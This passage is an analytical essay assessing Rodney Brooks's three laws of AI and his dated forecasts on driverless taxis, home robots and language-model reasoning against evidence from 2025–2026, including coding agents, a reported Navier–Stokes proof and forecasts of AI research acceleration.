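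Both figures are compatible with the second law, since people still direct and check the work. But according to the filing, the code contributed per engineer is over 45 times the 2024 level, so engineers can't be giving each line anything like the attention they once did. Human time per ride or per thousand lines of code would be a more useful measure, because a person can remain "somewhere in the loop" while doing a smaller and smaller share of the work. It would also help to know how often people have to correct Claude, which neither percentage includes.

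Long tasks are hard to do reliably because small risks add up. An agent that gets each step right 99.9% of the time and can't recover from mistakes will complete a thousand-step task only 37% of the time. If it could instead catch and undo nine out of ten mistakes, its chance of success would rise to 90%.

Programming makes many mistakes easy to catch. Brooks describes asking ChatGPT how to do something on Apple's operating system and getting plausible names for functions that didn't exist. The linker, a program that joins pieces of code together, rejected them, and Brooks had to go back to ChatGPT himself. A coding agent can run the linker and try again without a person. (Machine-checked proofs need little human correction for much the same reason.)

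In January 2026 Brooks credited coding assistants with "real progress" in a "narrow use field", and presented them as a success for boxing in. "More training doesn't make things better necessarily," he wrote. "Boxing things in does." But the glass walls around an airport train limit the situations it can meet, while a linker checks a coding agent's work and leaves people free to ask for almost any program. If automatic checking counts as boxing in, the third law allows for quite general systems wherever their work is easy to check.

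Research has fewer such checks, because a linker can't test whether an experiment was worth running. Claude's supervisors may still be catching many odd mistakes there. Even so, a rise from under 1% to 26% in six months is hard to reconcile with rare cases taking decades to fix, unless the supervisors are doing much more of the work than Anthropic's estimate implies.

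## How have Brooks's forecasts and doubts held up?

Together, Brooks's three laws are an argument against forecasts of very fast AI progress. If demonstrations make a system look more capable than it is, human helpers hide its limits, and the last rare failures are slow to fix, then people who extrapolate from what they have seen will expect too much too soon. In January 2026 Brooks guessed that believers in language models and humanoid robots would promise that household and care robots were coming very soon, and wrote "I pre-emptively disagree with them."

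None of the laws measures how fast AI improves, which weakens this argument. A system can be worse than it looks and still be improving quickly. One common measure of progress is the length of the software tasks, in hours of skilled human work, that the best AI systems complete with a 50% success rate. *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* (Williams, 2026) reports that this length has doubled roughly every seven months since 2019, and every three to four months since 2024. If demonstrations lead people to overestimate this length tenfold, the systems need a little over three doublings to catch up with the inflated estimate, which would take about a year at one doubling every three and a half months. Even a thousandfold gap would take only about three years to close.

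The third law suggests an objection to that calculation. A machine that succeeds half the time is far less reliable than a taxi needs to be, and if rare failures really take decades to remove, the measure could keep doubling for years while machines still need supervision.

### The forecasts of 2018

On 1 January 2018 Brooks published a list of dated forecasts about self-driving cars, AI and robotics, and space travel, and promised to review them every year until 2050. He labelled them NET (no earlier than a given year), BY (by a given year) or NIML (not in my lifetime, meaning not before 2050). In January 2026 he judged that they had "held up pretty well" and had been a little too optimistic. The tables in his July 2026 review have 43 rows.

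| Form of forecast | Rows | What would make it wrong |
|---|---|---|
| NET only | 27 | The thing happens too early |
| NIML | 6 | The thing happens before 2050 |
| NET and BY | 5 | The thing happens too early or too late |
| BY only | 4 | The thing happens too late |
| NET for a laboratory demonstration, a plain year for a product | 1 | The demonstration comes too early, or the product misses its year |

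So 33 of the 43 come true if the thing never happens at all. (The 2018 post gives one taxi forecast as NET 2022 where the 2026 tables have NET 2021, but this doesn't affect the count.)

Making a NET forecast can still take courage. Brooks keeps a list of twenty predictions about self-driving cars that executives had made by 2017. Eighteen of them had dates up to 2025, and by his count none came true. Saying "not before 2028" contradicted many confident people. But a NET forecast counts as correct however long after its date the event happens. Brooks had forecast that no robot would be able to help elderly people with several tasks, such as washing and getting out of bed, before 2028. In July he marked this correct, eighteen months early, while saying that the real date was "much, much further away".

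The ten other rows are more informative. Brooks expected that space tourists would fly more than once a week by 2026, that two American companies would launch people into orbit by 2022, and that a conversational agent with long-term memory would be in use by 2025. He counts all three forecasts as too optimistic. He also expected a major city to ban human drivers from a sizeable area by 2031, and now thinks that forecast is in "grave danger". These misses fit his general view that new technology takes longer than people, including him, expect.

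They are much less informative about the parts of AI that have advanced fastest. None of the 43 rows covers when a machine will write software, prove a theorem or pass an exam. The AI rows are mostly about robots, animal-like minds, and what journalists and investors would say. In the text below the tables, Brooks predicted that AI would consist of "point solutions for a long, long time to come", meaning systems that each do one job. That forecast did badly, because within about five years people were using a single language model to translate, write code and answer questions on almost any subject.

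### The next big thing

In one row, Brooks forecast that a generally agreed "next big thing" in AI "beyond deep learning" (the training of neural networks with many layers) would emerge between 2023 and 2027. He added that somebody would already have published papers on it. He counts LLMs as that next big thing because researchers published their underlying design in June 2017 and LLMs became the dominant topic in AI during 2023. ChatGPT was already famous in December 2022, and he admits he was lucky with the date.

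This forecast could have failed in either direction, so Brooks deserves some credit for it. Counting it as correct is generous, though, because LLMs are deep learning. When a commenter called Yann objected in 2018 that deep learning was not going away, Brooks replied that he meant the hype would move on to a new "poster child". LLMs do qualify on that reading, but it makes the forecast more about hype than about technology.

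Brooks also didn't recognize the next big thing when it arrived. Slashdot's *Rodney Brooks Reviews 5-Year-Old Predictions* (2023) quotes him in January 2023 saying of ChatGPT that people were "completely misjudging some new AI demo". He thought the next big thing might be neuro-symbolic AI, which combines neural networks with explicit rules. People may have been overrating ChatGPT as it was then, but Brooks couldn't tell from the first law how quickly ChatGPT's successors would improve.

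A year later, Brooks warned that another AI winter, a collapse in funding and interest, might be "just around the corner", according to the Los Angeles Times article *Excited about AI and self-driving cars?* (2024). Nearly three years after his warning, no such collapse has happened.

### Driverless taxis

Brooks forecast that driverless taxi services would not reach 50 of the 100 biggest American cities before 2028. In July 2026 he marked this correct too. Waymo had been in five cities in 2025 and planned to be in ten by the end of 2026, and he couldn't see it growing fivefold in the following year. He is probably right, since Waymo still had only 13 operating areas by November. The total depends a little on what counts as a city, because several of the 100 biggest are suburbs of Phoenix, where Waymo already operates, but counting them separately won't bring the total to 50.

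Brooks agreed to count services that have remote staff for this forecast, but he has not done so for his forecast that no driverless taxi service would offer arbitrary pick-up and drop-off points before 2032, even in a restricted part of one city. In January 2025 he conceded that Waymo had a service in San Francisco that "looks and feels like this", eight years early. He did not mark the forecast wrong, but introduced a new category that month, "hemming and hawing", for things that seem to have arrived but depend on people whom the companies don't disclose.

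There is a reasonable case for this. In 2018 a self-driving car meant one that needed no human help on the way, and the executives were promising such cars. Brooks also wrote then that his milestones were about "viable sustainable businesses", and paying remote staff makes a business harder to sustain. Riders also have limited choice over where the car stops. Brooks says Waymo decides where to pick him up and rarely drops him right at his house.

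The case against the strict definition is stronger. The 2018 wording doesn't exclude remote staff, and the comment next to it, that Uber and Lyft can already do this, describes what the rider gets. Brooks also relaxed his definition for the 50-city forecast, where he expected to be right anyway, but kept it strict where relaxing it would make his forecast wrong by eight years. And if the second law is true, most successes will have a person in the loop. The strict definition doesn't count those successes, so it makes his forecasts very hard to prove wrong.

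Waymo has remote staff, and its cars may stop a few yards from the door, but it still sells roughly the service Brooks said nobody would sell before 2032. He should probably score that forecast as wrong.

### Robots in the home

Brooks has done better on robots. He forecast that a robot able to get around almost any American home, with its steps and clutter, would appear as a laboratory demonstration no earlier than 2026, as an expensive product no earlier than 2030 and as an affordable one no earlier than 2035. In July 2026 he knew of no such demonstration and said the product dates were "in real danger". A delay can't make a "no earlier than" forecast wrong, so he seems to treat the dates as rough estimates of when the robot will arrive, which is a harder test than the one he scores himself on.

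Current reporting mostly supports Brooks's pessimism. *Media Monitor* (2026), a news digest, summarizes an MIT Technology Review article of 8 October 2026, which reports that the most advanced humanoid robots can do complex tasks they have seen before but are very likely to fail at anything outside their training data. Neo, a $20,000 home robot from the company 1X, still needs a remote operator for most tasks. Jensen Huang, who runs the chip maker Nvidia, had claimed in January that humanoids would match human ability within the year. Jonathan Hurst of Agility Robotics thinks humanoids are ten years away from doing useful work in homes. Because Agility makes humanoids, he has less reason than Brooks to understate their prospects.

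Scale is another problem. Brooks cites a chief executive who expects humanoids in 10% of American households by 2030, or about 13 million homes. Companies shipped roughly 15,000 humanoids worldwide in 2025.

There are some signs of progress. Physical Intelligence, a robotics company, reported "early signs" that its model π0.7 could combine skills it learned to do a task nobody had trained it on. Asked to cook a sweet potato in an air fryer, the robot did part of the job after a few false starts but didn't finish without step-by-step coaching. According to *Media Monitor*, the company later found a small amount of relevant training data that might explain even the partial success. The University of Georgia's *Robots pour cocktails and run marathons, but still can’t multitask* describes robot hands as "getting close" because robots can now grip delicately, but it puts general-purpose robots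 years away.

Brooks thinks hands will take much longer, partly because touch data is scarce. Fortune (2026) reports that he objects to how two humanoid makers, Tesla and Figure, train their robots on videos of people working. Better evidence about existing robots may come soon. *These Humanoid Robots Will Bring Clarity to All the Hype* (Black, 2026) points out that Agility's stock-market listing in November will bring quarterly updates on demand and on how its robots compare with human workers.

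Hands are also the subject of one of five predictions for the decade to January 2036. Brooks, in *Five new technology predictions for the next decade*, wrote in 2025 that the dexterity of robots in use will "remain pathetic compared to human hands". He also predicted that:

- Waymo and Amazon's Zoox will decide whether self-driving cars succeed in the United States;
- successful quantum computers will simulate physical systems directly instead of running general programs;
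- researchers will try out alternatives to today's artificial neurons, without a clear winner by 2036;
- companies will surround LLMs with mechanisms that box them in, and models that can explain which data led to an output will be "key" to tolerable products.

Unlike a NET forecast, most of these can fail if nothing happens. But people could easily disagree about what counts as "pathetic" or "key". Brooks already sees the links that Google's Gemini gives with its answers as a start on the last one. A link helps a reader check an answer, but it doesn't show which training data produced the answer.

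### Can language models reason?

In the 2024 post on the three laws, Brooks wrote that "LLMs cannot reason at all" by any reasonable definition. He argued that they do not do what people do when they reason, and that calling what they do "reasoning but different" leads to "gross failures in predicting how well the technology will work". In January 2026 he added that an LLM has learned which word is likely to come next rather than facts about the world, so it produces something that only sounds like an answer.

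His appeal to prediction is helpful because it makes the claim testable. Somebody who believed in July 2024 that LLMs couldn't reason at all would hardly have expected them to solve a famous mathematics problem two years later. On 8 September 2026 OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of seven for which a mathematics institute offers a million-dollar prize. *"Why would you ruin your career?"* (Live Science, September 2026) reports that about 10,000 AI agents found the solution in 88 hours. The computer-checked proof shows that the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says that OpenAI took up the method after hearing of his unpublished work, which OpenAI denies having seen. Even if Buckmaster is right, turning a method into a computer-checked proof takes a long chain of correct steps.

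Exam scores have also risen quickly. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan et al., January 2025) introduced a test of very hard questions from many disciplines, on which the best model scored 8%. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, November 2026) reports a score of 74.2%, though the newer model could use tools, which probably accounts for some of the gain. A person who told Brooks in 2024 that LLMs were "reasoning but different" would have predicted all this better than he did.

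A defender could reply that *reasoning* means reasoning the way people do. LLMs may well not do that, and no proof or exam score could show that they do. But Brooks made the claim to predict what LLMs will be able to do, and under this definition it doesn't predict that.

Thousands of agents tried out ideas and a proof checker threw out the mistakes, so the defender could also credit the system as a whole and argue that perhaps no LLM did any reasoning by itself. But the checker can only reject steps. The agents had to propose a chain of steps that it would accept, and there are far too many possible chains to find one by blind guessing. LLMs learn to predict the next word, but this doesn't show that they can't reason. The next line of a correct proof depends on the mathematics, so a program that predicts it well may have to work out some of the mathematics.

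A better defence is that real reasoning should also work on problems where nothing checks the answer. Mathematics is close to a closed world in Brooks's sense, because fixed rules determine whether a step is valid. The Navier–Stokes proof is therefore strong evidence against what he said about reasoning, but hardly any evidence against the third law.

### How fast is AI improving?

The evidence for rapid progress is also strongest where answers are easy to check. METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, examined Anthropic's internal data for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (November 2026). It estimated that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and that most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research. Anthropic redacted most of the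 evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the estimate properly. The first law is a reason for caution, since doing well on well-specified tasks doesn't guarantee general research ability. But METR estimated a rate of improvement, and the laws don't provide a competing estimate.

The AI Futures Project's *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026) drew a much bolder conclusion. All its authors now expect that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. They put the chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028 at 35% to 65%. Their main evidence is an estimate that AI is already speeding up one laboratory's research, so their forecast depends heavily on how far that speed-up extends beyond work that is easy to check.

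In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan see a "growing chasm" between what AI can do on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. They expect capabilities to keep improving quickly and take the automation of AI research seriously, but they argue that people and organizations will determine the pace of AI's effects. Their argument is probably the best current version of Brooks's doubts, because accepting it doesn't require denying what AI systems can already do.

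Brooks makes a similar distinction in *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment*, an August 2026 essay arguing that research, hype and deployment run at different speeds, and that people make bad forecasts when they jump from one to another. New ideas take ten to twenty years to reach a solid laboratory demonstration, after which improvements may arrive every six months. Software then typically takes twenty years or more to spread. His example is Linux, which began in 1991 and which Microsoft adopted only in 2012. Linux may be a poor guide to AI, though, since Claude took over most of the coding at Anthropic less than four years after ChatGPT's release. Anthropic is unusually willing to adopt its own product, but an AI company's own research is also where fast adoption would speed up progress most.

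Experienced forecasters have underestimated AI as well. Williams cites a 2022 tournament in which superforecasters, people with a proven record of good predictions, gave only a 2.3% chance that an AI would reach a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. An AI did so in July 2025. This shows that people who are generally good at forecasting and sensibly suspicious of dramatic claims can still be badly wrong about AI. But one such surprise doesn't prove bad judgement, since events with a 2.3% chance should happen about one time in forty.

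Williams is sympathetic to what he calls *responsible AI scepticism*, which accepts that capabilities are improving rapidly and doubts only that superintelligence will quickly follow and transform the world. He thinks the good sceptical arguments concern the speed and scale of AI progress, not its direction. None is decisive, so sceptics have to accept that their opponents may be right, and governments should take that possibility seriously. Brooks's 2024 claim about reasoning fails this standard because it denied an ability that LLMs were about to display.

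His latest essay comes much closer to meeting it. On 8 November 2026, Brooks (2026) granted in *Does until it doesn’t and doesn’t until it does* that neural networks and reinforcement learning (training by reward) are having "tremendous success after success". He compared them to steam power, which repeatedly transformed the world for two centuries before new inventions stopped depending on it. Current methods may also stop producing advances, he wrote, but nobody knows when, or how far they can go first.

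The comparison with steam doesn't support forecasts of slow change. Steam changed the world enormously before it was overtaken, and steam turbines still generate much of the world's electricity. Yann, the 2018 commenter, had used the same analogy to argue the other side, writing that deep learning was like thermal engines in general, which outlived the steam engine.
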